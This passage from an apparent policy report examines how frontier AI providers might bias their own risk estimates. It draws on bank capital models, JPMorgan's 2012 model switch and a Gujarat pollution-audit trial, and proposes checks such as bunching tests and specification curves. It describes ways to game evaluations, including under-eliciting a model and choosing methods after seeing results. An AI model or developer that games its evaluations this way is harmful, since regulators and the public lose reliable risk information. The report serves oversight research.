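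OpenAI may well have intended the narrower meaning from the start. But in this dispute, as in the one over Grok Code Fast 1, the company reported the unfavourable result and then interpreted its own rule in a way that reduced the consequences. An auditor who checked only the estimates would have found nothing wrong in either case.

### Testimony and missing records

The closest thing to direct evidence of pressure on estimates comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, which set the company's thresholds. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He added that he didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. Karnofsky was well placed to know about the pressure, but he was also explaining why Anthropic had abandoned its binding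 commitments, so he had reason to stress how badly they had worked. He may also be a poor judge of whether the calls were reasonable, since people who lean towards a convenient answer usually don't notice that they're doing it.

A developer can also avoid an unfavorable result by relying on an old evaluation. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. In February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3, that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later added that Google had run further safety tests and found the model safe to release. Seven days after the update, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro and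 published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model. If so, users had access to a frontier model for seven days while Google cited the evaluations of an older one, though the further tests may have been thorough.

Gallagher also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 but that outside assessments of whether the companies followed them were still limited. Public model cards are a poor source for such assessments because they contain the final method and result but not the alternatives that a team tried and dropped. The records behind a Model Report are more likely to include those alternatives. Providers send Model Reports to the AI Office and have to publish at most a summary, so anyone studying motivated modelling in them would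 need help from the AI Office or the providers.

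## What happened when banks and factories supplied their own compliance figures?

Banks have given regulators their own risk estimates for decades. Researchers can compare many of these estimates with what happened afterwards, which nobody can yet do for AI. These comparisons show that banks' estimates tended to be too low where a low figure saved the bank money, even though supervisors had approved the models. Pollution readings from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had a similar problem, and a trial there tested a remedy.

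### How a bank's own model sets its capital

A bank lends mostly borrowed money, including its customers' deposits. Regulators make it fund part of each loan with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders take the first losses. Banks generally find capital more expensive than deposits, so they want to hold as little as the rules allow.

The rules come from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from many countries. They set the capital for a loan roughly like this:

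required capital = loan × risk weight × 8%

Under the committee's first agreement, from 1988, an ordinary company loan had a risk weight of 100%, so the bank needed EUR 8 of capital for every EUR 100 it lent, whether the borrower was solid or close to bankruptcy. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks calculate risk weights from their own models. The most important input is the probability of default, the chance that the borrower will fail to meet its debts within a year. A fixed formula turns this probability into a risk weight.

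A small cut in the probability of default can save a bank a lot of capital, especially for the safest borrowers, where the formula is steepest. At a probability of 0.38%, the risk weight is about 65% and the bank needs EUR 5.19 of capital per EUR 100 lent, compared with EUR 6.09 at 0.54%.

German supervisors examined a bank's risk model before approving it, and the bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years. The bank then had to validate the model every year. Once it had moved a group of loans to the new system, it couldn't move individual loans back. The Code has no comparable step in which the AI Office approves a provider's risk model before the provider uses it.

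### The same borrower, with and without a reward for a low estimate

Supervisors approved German banks' models one group of loans at a time. For several years, the capital a bank had to hold therefore depended on its own estimates for some loans but not others, and it reported default probabilities for both. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used this overlap to test whether banks changed their estimates when those estimates affected their capital requirements. The data covered company loans of at least EUR 1.5 million from 2008 to 2012 and included 45 banks that had adopted the new system.

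| | Capital depended on the bank's estimate | Capital did not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of default reported | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Share of loans that defaulted | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks slightly overestimated defaults on loans where the estimate didn't affect their required capital, and clearly underestimated them where it did. The two groups of loans might have differed in other ways, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two banks at once, one under each system. Both banks estimated the probability that the same company would default in the next year, and the bank whose capital depended on the estimate reported a probability 22% to 29% lower. For a typical borrower, that reduced the required capital by around 11% to 15%.

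The banks charged higher interest on the loans they described as safer, even when the borrower and the year were the same, which suggests that they knew more than they reported. Behn and colleagues had to infer these rates and could do so for only a small part of the sample, so this is weaker evidence than the default figures.

The underestimates were also largest where they paid best. Behn and colleagues sorted the loans into four equal groups by reported probability and calculated how much capital the banks would have needed if they had used actual default rates:

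| Reported probability of default | Actual rate compared with reported | Capital per EUR 100 from reported figures | Capital per EUR 100 from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 times | EUR 1.9 | EUR 6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | EUR 3.9 | EUR 7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | EUR 6.7 | EUR 9.4 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 times | EUR 13.5 | EUR 14.3 |

Honest errors would produce part of this pattern, because sorting loans by an imperfect estimate puts many underestimates in the lowest group. But honest errors would also put too many overestimates in the highest group, where the banks also underestimated defaults. Behn and colleagues calculated that the banks would have needed another EUR 34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, 76% more than they had to hold.

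The underestimates were worse for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before it. The banks don't seem to have lowered their old estimates, because an existing loan's reported probability of default hardly changed when it moved to the new system. A supervisor would easily notice if a bank cut thousands of old estimates on the day they began to count, but a new loan has no earlier estimate to compare with.

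Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud, and they discuss several less damning explanations. One is that a bank wins new customers mainly where its model is too optimistic, because it can offer them the best terms. It would then underestimate its risks unintentionally. This could explain some of the bias on new loans, but it fits poorly with the higher interest rates. Another explanation is that rigid rules stopped banks from correcting bad models, but the gap between required capital and losses was larger under the version of the rules that gave banks more freedom. Supervisors may have missed the bias because they examined models one at a time, had much less data than the researchers, and didn't see the interest rates.

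### What different banks reported about the same loan

American regulators collect default probability estimates from banks that share a large loan. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared these estimates for 15 banks and almost 15,000 loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan, they measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median reported estimate.

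One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower default probabilities. The link remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, so it isn't explained only by lasting differences between banks. Across whole loan portfolios, the default probabilities reported by low-capital and high-capital banks differed by up to one percentage point. With a typical portfolio, a bank could raise its capital ratio by up to a third by reporting lower probabilities.

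The link with capital was stronger for large loans and for privately owned borrowers. There is less public information about private companies, so banks have more room for judgement. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in the interest rates on their loans, which suggests that these banks left relevant information out of their reported estimates.

Plosser and Santos compared banks with each other, not with actual defaults, so they couldn't have detected a bias that all the banks shared. Banks can also disagree for honest reasons. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, traced disagreement to differences in credit models and private information as well as to incentives. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, studied nine large American banks and found that their default probabilities for shared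 loans differed substantially, but that only a few banks were systematically high or low. The link between low capital and optimistic estimates is therefore stronger evidence of bias than disagreement alone, because honest differences would not normally make a bank's estimates more optimistic whenever it runs short of capital.

### Under-reported trading risk

Banks also hold capital against losses on the shares, bonds and other assets they trade. They usually measure this risk by "value at risk", the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Bankers call a larger loss an exception. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with a good model should average about 0.63 exceptions per quarter. A bank that takes more risk should average the same number, because it should report a higher value at risk.

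Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted the exceptions of 16 large commercial banks from 2002 to 2013. The average was 0.54 per quarter, close to the expected number, but it was 0.09 before 2007 and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. The models therefore failed during the financial crisis, when regulators most needed them.

Even an honest bank can have exceptions in a crisis, so Begley and colleagues tested whether exceptions also depended on the bank's need for capital. They controlled for fixed differences between banks and for events that affected all banks in a quarter. When a bank's capital ratio fell by one standard deviation, the bank had on average 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. Reported value at risk also rose less with past market volatility when a bank was short of capital. The researchers think these banks may have chosen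 volatility figures that suited them, which a modeller can usually defend.

### JPMorgan changes its model

In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, the unit that invested the bank's spare money, exceeded its value-at-risk limit four days in a row. Its traders had built up huge positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. On 30 January, the office switched to a new value-at-risk model. According to the teaching case *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, the switch immediately appeared to halve the risk.

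The positions eventually lost at least USD 6.2 billion. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, treats the new model as a way of getting back under the limit. Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going* (2013), a press account of the report and the hearing, says that approval for the changes in risk measurement went up to the chief executive. The bank had also reported hundreds of breaches of its risk rules to its regulator. When a senator asked at the hearing whether the new risk measurements should have been a red flag, an official from that regulator said yes.

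The model also contained a mistake. JPMorgan's own task force reported in January 2013 that a spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers when the modeller had meant to use their average. This made markets look calmer than they were and lowered the value-at-risk estimate. JPMorgan had gone back to its old model in spring 2012.

This case probably involved both honest error and motivated modelling. The spreadsheet mistake may have been accidental, but staff who wanted a lower figure had little reason to look for it.

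### Why a bank picks a favourable model

Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, describes the difficulty as a "hidden model" problem. A bank may have several plausible models and know which one describes its risks best. The supervisor sees the model that the bank submits, but not what the bank knows about the alternatives. Put very simply, the bank gains from submitting the optimistic model if:

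saving from lower capital > probability of detection × penalty

Suppose the optimistic model lets a bank hold EUR 500 million less capital, and capital costs it 6% a year more than other funding. The bank then saves EUR 30 million a year. If the supervisor has a 25% chance of exposing the model each year, the penalty must exceed EUR 120 million to deter the bank. If better audits raise the chance to 50%, the penalty only has to exceed EUR 60 million.

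The supervisor can also reduce the saving. If required capital changed only half as much with the bank's risk estimate, the optimistic model would save the bank EUR 15 million a year, and the supervisor could deter the bank with fewer audits. The published version of *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* recommends a compromise in which the supervisor audits risk models but, because audits are expensive, also makes capital depend less on estimated risk than would be ideal.

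Another option is to wait for losses and penalise banks that had reported low risk. Colliard considers this a powerful tool, but says it needs changing where models disagree about rare disasters. If the losses that would expose the optimistic model occur once in 50 years, the penalty in the example above would have to exceed EUR 1.5 billion, and a bank that had just suffered such losses might be unable to pay it.

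The delay before a penalty can also make it too weak to deter a struggling bank, even if it would deter a healthy one. Begley and colleagues point out that a bank short of capital gains most from a low risk estimate now, and may find it easier to raise money by the time the penalty comes.

### What the regulators tried

Regulators have long penalised banks for exceptions, which are losses larger than the bank's value-at-risk figure. They find these by comparing past figures with later results, a check known as backtesting. The bank calculates its own ten-day value at risk and holds at least three times that amount as capital. The multiplier rises if the bank has had five or more exceptions in the past year, and reaches four at ten or more.

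The higher multiplier does little more than offset the low figure. Suppose the correct ten-day value at risk is EUR 100 million, so an honest bank, with a multiplier of three, holds EUR 300 million. If a bank reports EUR 75 million instead and its trading results follow a normal distribution, it will have about ten exceptions a year. Its multiplier then rises to four, and it has to hold the same EUR 300 million as the honest bank, though it has held less until then. A bank that reports EUR 60 million holds only EUR 240 million even at the highest multiplier. The rest of the deterrent has to come from the stricter supervision that follows a bad result.

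Begley and colleagues found signs that this stricter supervision matters mainly to banks that have so far avoided it. Banks just over the threshold of five exceptions had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just under it. Banks under the threshold apparently took care to stay there because they had more to lose from further exceptions. Some of the difference could also arise because banks over the threshold had worse models. The sample has only 497 quarterly observations, most with no exceptions, so few can be near the threshold.

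Banks can also make backtesting easier to pass by including other income in the results. Suppose a bank reports a value at risk of EUR 100 million, loses EUR 110 million on its positions and earns EUR 20 million in fees on the same day. If it counts the fees, its loss is EUR 90 million, which is below the value at risk, so the day isn't recorded as an exception. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks tested their models with profit figures that included fees and trades made during the day, and that this could lead to bad models being accepted. Tighter rules don't always help. Sizova found that American banks reported lower risk, and under-reported it more often, after a change in regulation meant to capture their market risk better.

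Regulators have also required banks to assess the same set of loans or trades, known as a common test portfolio, so that banks can't attribute differences in their estimates to having safer customers. In a 2013 exercise, the Basel Committee found that differences in modelling could move some banks' capital ratios by up to two percentage points in either direction from a benchmark of 10%. The exercise identified the outliers but not which banks' estimates were correct. Plosser and Santos warn that if banks know regulators will look for outliers, they may report what they expect other banks to report, which would bring the estimates closer together without making them more accurate.

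The European Central Bank went further and sent inspectors. Its Targeted Review of Internal Models began in 2017 and, according to Behn and colleagues, involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff. When the bank closed the review in 2021, it reported that the risk-weighted assets covered by the examined models had risen by about 12%, or EUR 275 billion. At a capital requirement of 8%, that means roughly EUR 22 billion more capital. Inspectors with access to the models and data had found a lot to correct, even though supervisors had already approved the models. The new figures may still be wrong, since nobody has yet compared them with a long record of later losses.

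The last remedy, the output floor, limits how much a bank can gain from its own models. Under the final version of Basel III, a bank's total risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5% of what the standard rules would give. The EU is phasing this in until 2030. The floor applies to the bank's total and not to each loan, but applying it to single loans in the German data shows roughly what it can do. For an unsecured company loan of EUR 100 with the standard risk weight of 100%, the floor would correspond to EUR 5.80 of capital. For the loans that looked safest, the banks' estimates gave EUR 1.90 and actual defaults implied EUR 6.10, so the floor would have closed most of the gap. For loans in the third group, actual defaults implied EUR 9.40, but the floor would have changed nothing because the banks' figure of EUR 6.70 was already above it.

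A floor also has drawbacks. It treats a bank with very safe loans the same as one that only claims to have them. In an early draft of his paper, Colliard argued that banks constrained by a floor would lend less, which would raise interest rates and could tempt other banks to adopt optimistic models. The effects of the Basel III floor will take years to measure.

### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Honest figures were no easier to get from factories in Gujarat than from banks, even though a factory's current emissions can be measured, while a bank has to estimate future losses. The state required many industrial plants to submit yearly pollution audits by outside auditors. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose customers.

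Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested a different arrangement, which they describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Working with the state's pollution regulator, they divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept the old system for the two years of the trial. In the other, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives in several ways at once:

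- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could no longer choose.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, usually within days.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors according to how well their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot). When independent engineers repeated the measurements, they found that 59% did. The auditors' readings were bunched just below the legal limit, while the engineers' readings at the same plants were spread widely on both sides of it. People who invented readings evidently chose values that would pass without looking too good to be true.

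Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants where they had been assigned at random and faced repeat measurements. So auditors had reported falsely under the old system because honest reports could lose them business, not because they lacked skill or equipment.

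The plants' emissions then fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. A drop of that size would move a plant from the 50th percentile of a normal distribution to about the 42nd. Duflo and colleagues changed only the information that reached the regulator, which could fine plants or close them. They didn't change the legal limits or ask the plants to install anything.

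The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment without repeat measurements might have done little, since an auditor could still have saved effort by inventing readings. The trial also covered only one industry regulator in one state, where the old system was so corrupt that there was a lot to gain. Auditors elsewhere may already be more honest, in which case the same reform would change less.

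### What carries over to AI

Given the bank studies, it would be surprising if AI providers were immune to motivated modelling. The German banks had experienced risk teams, approved models and yearly validation. They produced reasonable estimates when nothing depended on the result, but their estimates were too low where the figure determined their costs. AI providers are similarly free to choose their data and methods, the science they rely on is less mature, and no supervisor has to approve their models first.

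A bank can hold a little less capital each time it lowers a risk estimate, so all its estimates are under some downward pressure. A provider with a single threshold benefits only when it moves an estimate from above the limit to below it. If the limit is EUR 100 million, the provider gains a great deal by lowering an estimate from EUR 140 million to EUR 98 million, but nothing by lowering one from EUR 60 million to EUR 50 million. Providers therefore resemble the factories more than the banks, and their distorted estimates are likely to cluster just below the limit, as the factories' figures did.

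The greatest difference between banks and AI providers is that banks have records of many outcomes to check their estimates against. A bank with 10,000 similar loans and a reported default probability of 1% expects about 100 defaults a year. If the true probability is 2%, there will be about 200, and anyone with the data can see the mistake within a year. An AI provider might estimate a 1% chance per year that its model will contribute to a catastrophe when the true figure is 2%. The chance of 50 years without such a catastrophe is 61% at the estimated rate and 36% at the true rate. Even 50 years without one would therefore be only weak evidence that the estimate was right, and the model would have gone out of use long before then.

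Backtesting is therefore almost useless for catastrophic risks, and penalties after the event have the problem that Colliard identified. Frequent harms such as fraud or ransomware are more like bank loans because they leave records such as payments, insurance claims and police reports. However, these records are incomplete and seldom show which AI model was involved.

Behn and colleagues could compare almost 238,000 yearly loan records that all used the same definition of default. The Code, by contrast, covers only a few providers, which each release a few models a year and use their own scenarios, tiers and units. An output floor has to be set with a standard calculation, and none exists for AI risk.

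The lesson of the Gujarat trial applies best to test results. If the provider gives a second team access to the same model, that team can repeat a hacking test within days, as the engineers did with the dust readings. But a model's test score depends much more on the testers' effort than a dust reading does, so a gap between two teams' scores is weaker evidence of cheating than the gap between 7% and 59% in Gujarat. A repeat test also couldn't check the rest of the estimate, such as how many criminal groups will attack or how well their victims will defend themselves.

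Gujarat's plants also faced a limit that the state had set, and honest auditors were valuable because they could show when a plant exceeded it. An AI provider sets its own threshold, so an honest assessment can still end in the release of a dangerous model if the threshold allows too much risk. The plants cleaned up because the regulator could act on what the auditors reported. Similarly, a more truthful risk estimate will make an AI model safer only if a result above the threshold leads the provider to add safeguards or delay the release, and if the AI Office steps in when the provider does neither.

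## Which signs would point to motivated modelling?

Researchers found the German banks' bias by comparing more than 200,000 loan records with actual defaults. The AI Office will receive perhaps a few dozen estimates a year and will rarely learn the true figures, so it has to look for signs of bias in the estimates themselves and in how each provider arrived at them. Every sign has at least one innocent explanation, and checking for several of them requires records that providers don't have to submit.

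### Bunching below the threshold

Suppose the AI Office collects every estimate that landed within 10% of its threshold and finds that all six are on the permitted side. If honest results were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of this would be:

(1/2)^6 = 1/64, or 1.6%

Economists have a more formal test for bunching. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, explains it with a doctor who sends heart patients at random to two waiting rooms and plans to give a drug only to those in room A. If the patients find out, room A will be crowded. To measure crowding at a threshold, an analyst sorts the results into narrow bins, none of which straddles the threshold, and fits a smooth curve to the bins on each side separately. The analyst then compares the heights of the two curves at the threshold:

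θ = ln(density just above) − ln(density just below)

Without manipulation, θ should be close to zero. Bunching below a risk threshold would make it negative.

McCrary applied the test to 16,917 elections to the US House of Representatives and found no significant jump at the threshold for winning. But in 35,052 votes on the House floor, a proposal was 2.6 times as likely to pass by one or two votes as to fail by one or two.

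The AI Office will never have samples of that size. In McCrary's simulations with 1,000 results, the standard error of θ was about 0.18, so the density on one side had to be roughly 40% higher than on the other for the difference to be detected. With 30 results and the same bin settings, the standard error would be about 1.0, and the density would have to be about seven times as high. The formula isn't reliable for so few results, but it shows how large the problem is.

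Counting the estimates just above and just below the threshold needs less data, though still more than the AI Office is likely to have soon. Estimates given in words can't be counted this way. Suppose providers move half of the estimates that would have landed just above the threshold to just below it, so that 75% of the estimates near the threshold are below it instead of 50%. With six estimates near the threshold, the AI Office would have an 18% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, because the result would be significant only if all six were below. For an 80% chance, it would need about 23. Collecting that many would take almost three years if ten providers each released two models a year with four numerical estimates per model, and one estimate in ten landed near its threshold.

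A test that finds no manipulation is also weak evidence of honesty. *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design* (Fitzgerald, 2024) reports 45 such tests on data from 36 published studies. In over 44% of them, the data could not rule out a 50% jump in density at the threshold. Fitzgerald recommends that analysts first decide how large a jump would count as negligible, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. With only a dozen AI risk estimates, even a large jump would be hard to rule out.

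The test can also miss manipulation in both directions. McCrary's example is a teacher who raises some exam marks to a pass and lowers as many others to a fail, which leaves the numbers on each side unchanged. OpenAI has placed models in a stricter category when in doubt. If some providers do this while others understate their risk estimates, the two effects could cancel out.

### Why honest providers also end up just below

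The figure of 1/64 holds only if an honest provider stops at its first result. If that result is too high, Measure 4.2 requires the provider to add mitigations and assess the model again until the risk is acceptable. This is standard practice, and Ziosi and colleagues describe mitigation in general as reducing risk "until acceptability is reached". Safeguards cost money and annoy customers, so a provider will often stop adding them soon after it passes. The chance that six honest providers all finish just below their thresholds could therefore be close to 1, so bunching in the final estimates doesn't distinguish motivated modelling from ordinary compliance.

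A real jump can appear without any false figures, as it did in the House votes, where nobody miscounted. McCrary suspects that the jump arose because representatives trade votes and because mostly bills with a narrow majority behind them reach the floor.

To tell the two explanations apart, an investigator would need to know what happened before the final estimate. Suppose two providers both estimate EUR 140 million in March and EUR 98 million in May, because each has lowered the attack success rate in its calculation from 10% to 7%. The first provider added filters and account checks, then tested the model again and measured 7%. The second did not change its product, but replaced one study of comparable attacks with another. The first can show dated software changes and test results from before and after them, while the second can show only the new number in its spreadsheet and a reason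 for the change.

Dated drafts and first-pass estimates would reveal this difference, but the AI Office's *Code of Practice* does not mention either. The Model Report must compare the risk with safeguards in place with the risk from the fully elicited model, which shows how much the provider thinks its safeguards reduce the risk. The first provider would report a fall from EUR 140 million to EUR 98 million. The second would use the 7% in both figures, so the AI Office would see neither a fall nor the team's original estimate of EUR 140 million.

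The AI Office can request a provider's record of key decisions under Measure 10.1. But the provider may compile it after the request arrives, and a history that staff write two years later is weaker evidence than automatic file dates. Providers must also run lighter tests during development and keep a detailed description of their test results for at least ten years. An investigator could use those results to establish when a model had certain capabilities, but not when the provider estimated the damage.

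How far risk estimates fall below the limit may be weak evidence of motivated modelling. A new filter or identity check can cut the risk by a large amount at once, so estimates from honest providers should fall at varying distances below a EUR 100 million limit, such as at EUR 60 million, EUR 75 million and EUR 95 million. A team that adjusts assumptions can bring its estimate to just below the limit. Investigators should subtract the provider's safety margin from the limit before looking for this pattern, because a provider with a 20% margin would be aiming for EUR 80 million.

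### Revisions that mostly lower the estimate

An honest team should find some mistakes that made its risk estimate too high and some that made it too low. If a provider revises its estimate ten times, and each revision is equally likely to raise or lower it, the chance that at least nine lower it is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. Such a pattern is even more suspicious if the revisions stop as soon as the estimate meets the acceptance threshold.

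However, many risk teams start with deliberately pessimistic figures and refine them only where the first result is too high. This saves work, but it means that almost every revision lowers the estimate. A provider that uses this explanation should have a note from the start of the project describing its first figures as upper limits.

A better check is to compare how much effort the provider put into checking its estimates for different risks. If it revised a cyber estimate of EUR 140 million twelve times but never revisited a manipulation estimate that was well below its threshold, the threshold probably influenced where the team looked for errors. The German bank study similarly compared estimates that affected a bank's costs with estimates that didn't.

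The size of the revisions matters as well as their number. If nine upward revisions together add 3% to an estimate of EUR 140 million and one downward revision cuts it by 32%, the estimate still falls to EUR 98 million. A team that knows investigators count revisions could easily add some small upward ones.

Under the Code, the AI Office sees little of this history. Each update to a Model Report needs a dated changelog, but the changelog starts only after the provider submits the first version. However, if the AI Office considers a provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may submit an interim report with its reasons for release and its safety margin, then submit the full report up to 15 business days late. In that case, the AI Office has two dated versions to compare.

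### Changing the method after the first results

One sign of motivated modelling is that a provider changes its method after seeing the result. Suppose the ransomware provider takes the mean of nine experts' answers, gets EUR 140 million, and then decides that the median, EUR 90 million, is a better measure. The team could have defended either choice if it had made it in advance, but here it knew that only the median would pass. JPMorgan's change of risk model in 2012 is the clearest known case.

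*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports that when AI systems acted as data analysts, actively searching for specifications (combinations of analytic choices) shifted their conclusions far more than differences in prior beliefs did. Having an auditor filter the analyses reduced the effect but didn't remove it. These were AI analysts, not risk teams, but the result is a reason to check when a provider chose its method, even if the method looks sound.

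A provider can have good reasons to change its method after a first result. The first run may reveal a software fault, or the model may score so high that the old test no longer measures anything. The Code also requires providers to use state-of-the-art methods, so they have to change their methods from time to time.

A provider that changes its estimation method can address most suspicion by applying the old and new methods to its current model, and the new method to its previous model. For example, if it replaces the mean with the median because the median is more reliable, it should also recalculate its older estimates with the median. Changing the rule only for the one estimate that had failed would look much worse.

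Model Reports must describe how the provider conducted and scored its tests, but they only have to cover the methods it finally used. The AI Office would have to request any earlier methods as key decisions, and it may not know they existed.

### One-sided sensitivity analyses

A sensitivity analysis shows how much an estimate changes when an input changes. If it tests only changes that lower the estimate, it can make the result look more robust than it is. Suppose the ransomware provider reports EUR 98 million, from 50 groups, 4 attempts, a 7% success rate and EUR 7 million of damage per attack. It adds that the estimate would be EUR 88 million with 45 groups, EUR 86 million with 3.5 attempts, and EUR 84 million with a 6% success rate. It doesn't report that the estimate would be EUR 108 million with 55 groups, EUR 110 million with 4.5 attempts, and EUR 112 million with an 8% success rate.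 An increase of just over 2% in any one input would push the estimate over the threshold.

A sensitivity analysis that tests only lower values may be a sign of motivated modelling, but the provider may also have started with the highest plausible values. If so, it can cite the range in its sources. The Code doesn't explicitly require a sensitivity analysis of the risk estimate, although the Model Report must explain uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model. If the provider reports its inputs, anyone can run the missing tests with a calculator. A one-sided analysis is therefore one of the easiest signs to check, but it is weak evidence of motive because a careless team might produce the same one.

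### Where does the estimate fall among the alternatives?

Changing one input at a time misses the combined effect of several small choices that all shift the result in the same direction. Specification-curve analysis captures this effect by calculating the result for every defensible combination of choices. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) developed it in *Specification Curve* for published research, where they found that results often depend on decisions that are simultaneously defensible, arbitrary and motivated.

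The analyst lists the choices behind a result and the reasonable options for each, and removes combinations that are invalid or redundant. They then calculate the result for every remaining combination and plot the results from lowest to highest, with marks underneath that show which options produced each one.

Simonsohn and colleagues tried this on a disputed study which claimed that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Five decisions, such as which storms to exclude, produced 1,728 reasonable specifications. Only 37 gave statistically significant support for the claim, and 20 pointed in the opposite direction. A researcher who wanted either result could have published any specification that produced it, but the curve shows that these specifications are unusual.

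For the ransomware model, the options could be:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 45 | 50 | 55 |
| Attempts per group per year | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Success rate | 9% | 10% | 11% |
| Average damage | EUR 6 million | EUR 7 million | EUR 8 million |

These give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 estimates, from EUR 85 million to EUR 218 million, with a median of about EUR 139 million. Only five are below EUR 100 million. If the provider submitted EUR 85 million, it chose the lowest of the 81.

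Analysts can compare curves between providers more easily if they divide each alternative by the submitted estimate, as *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) does for published papers. Here the median alternative is 1.6 times the submitted estimate. Larger risk models are also manageable. Murray and colleagues collect a best guess and a range for each factor, which already provides three values. Twelve such factors give 531,441 combinations, but Simonsohn and colleagues suggest drawing a random sample of a few thousand when there are too many to calculate.

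Simonsohn and colleagues add a statistical test of whether the curve as a whole could arise if there were no real effect. That test doesn't apply here, because nobody claims that ransomware causes zero damage. The submitted estimate's position on the curve matters instead.

That position depends on which options count as defensible, and the provider can influence this. If it persuades the analyst to add success rates of 5%, 6% and 7%, 47 of the resulting 162 combinations are at or below EUR 85 million, and the submitted estimate moves from the bottom of the curve to about the 29th percentile. A critic could do the reverse by adding 15% and 20%. Identifying what the two sides disagree about is still useful. If both accept the same options and the provider picked the lowest combination, it has to explain why. If they disagree about whether 5% is realistic, they can look for evidence about criminals.

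The obvious safeguard is to fix the options before anyone calculates the results. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) describes AI agents that reanalysed 324 finance papers this way. One agent fixed the list of alternatives before any agent estimated them, and none could read outside criticism of the paper. Such tools make large curves easy to produce, but *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that they could also let researchers pick the results they prefer, and that no set of alternatives is the "correct" one. A provider could compute its own curve in private and submit only a convenient estimate from it.

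Five of the 81 combinations (6%) pass, but this doesn't mean there is a 6% chance that the true damage is below EUR 100 million, because there is no reason to assume the combinations are equally likely. *IPMAN* (2026) describes a dispute over whether such an analysis should be used to find the range of possible estimates or the choices that matter most, and notes that scholars tend to favour the second use. That use is also safer for a regulator, because it shows which input to question first.

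*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applies the method to AI safety tests, using 18 combinations of benchmarks, models and rules for unreadable answers, and 384 specifications in a more exploratory analysis. It examines measured test results rather than estimates of damage, so it shows that such curves are practical for AI data but not that they can detect motivated modelling. The AI Office would need every input and its sources to draw a curve for a provider's risk estimate. The Model Report has to describe the results of the risk modelling, but a provider could do that without including the full calculation.

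### Flat estimates while capabilities jump

Suppose a provider's risk estimate for its previous model was EUR 98 million, based partly on a 7% success rate. Its new model solves far harder hacking tasks and the experts raise the success rate to 10%, but the estimate is still EUR 98 million. The higher success rate alone would have raised it to EUR 140 million, so the other inputs must have fallen by a combined 30%. The provider should be able to say which ones fell and why.

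Risk estimates may have fallen for good reasons. Safeguards may have improved, companies may have patched more of their software, or arrests may have reduced the number of active criminal groups. A jump in capability may also add little risk if attackers struggle mainly with something else, such as laundering the ransom. Such an explanation is more convincing if the evidence for it comes from outside the AI provider and dates from before the new estimate.

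Some evidence for this sign comes from banks short of capital, whose reported trading risk responded less to market volatility.

The AI Office has most of the data it needs to look for these signs. Model Reports contain test results and risk estimates, and describe how a model differs from the provider's earlier ones. Providers generally have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months if the models' capabilities have changed. The Framework must also include a forecast of when the provider expects to have a model above the highest risk tier it has reached so far. If a provider expected to reach the next cyber tier in early 2027, but places a much stronger model released that summer just below it, the AI Office can ask why the estimate differs from the forecast. The forecast may have been wrong, but the provider made it before it knew the result.

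### External scores well above internal ones

If an outside team tests the same model on the same tasks and gets a much higher score, the provider probably under-elicited its model, which lowered its risk estimate. Repeat measurements in Gujarat similarly exposed false readings bunched just below the legal limit.

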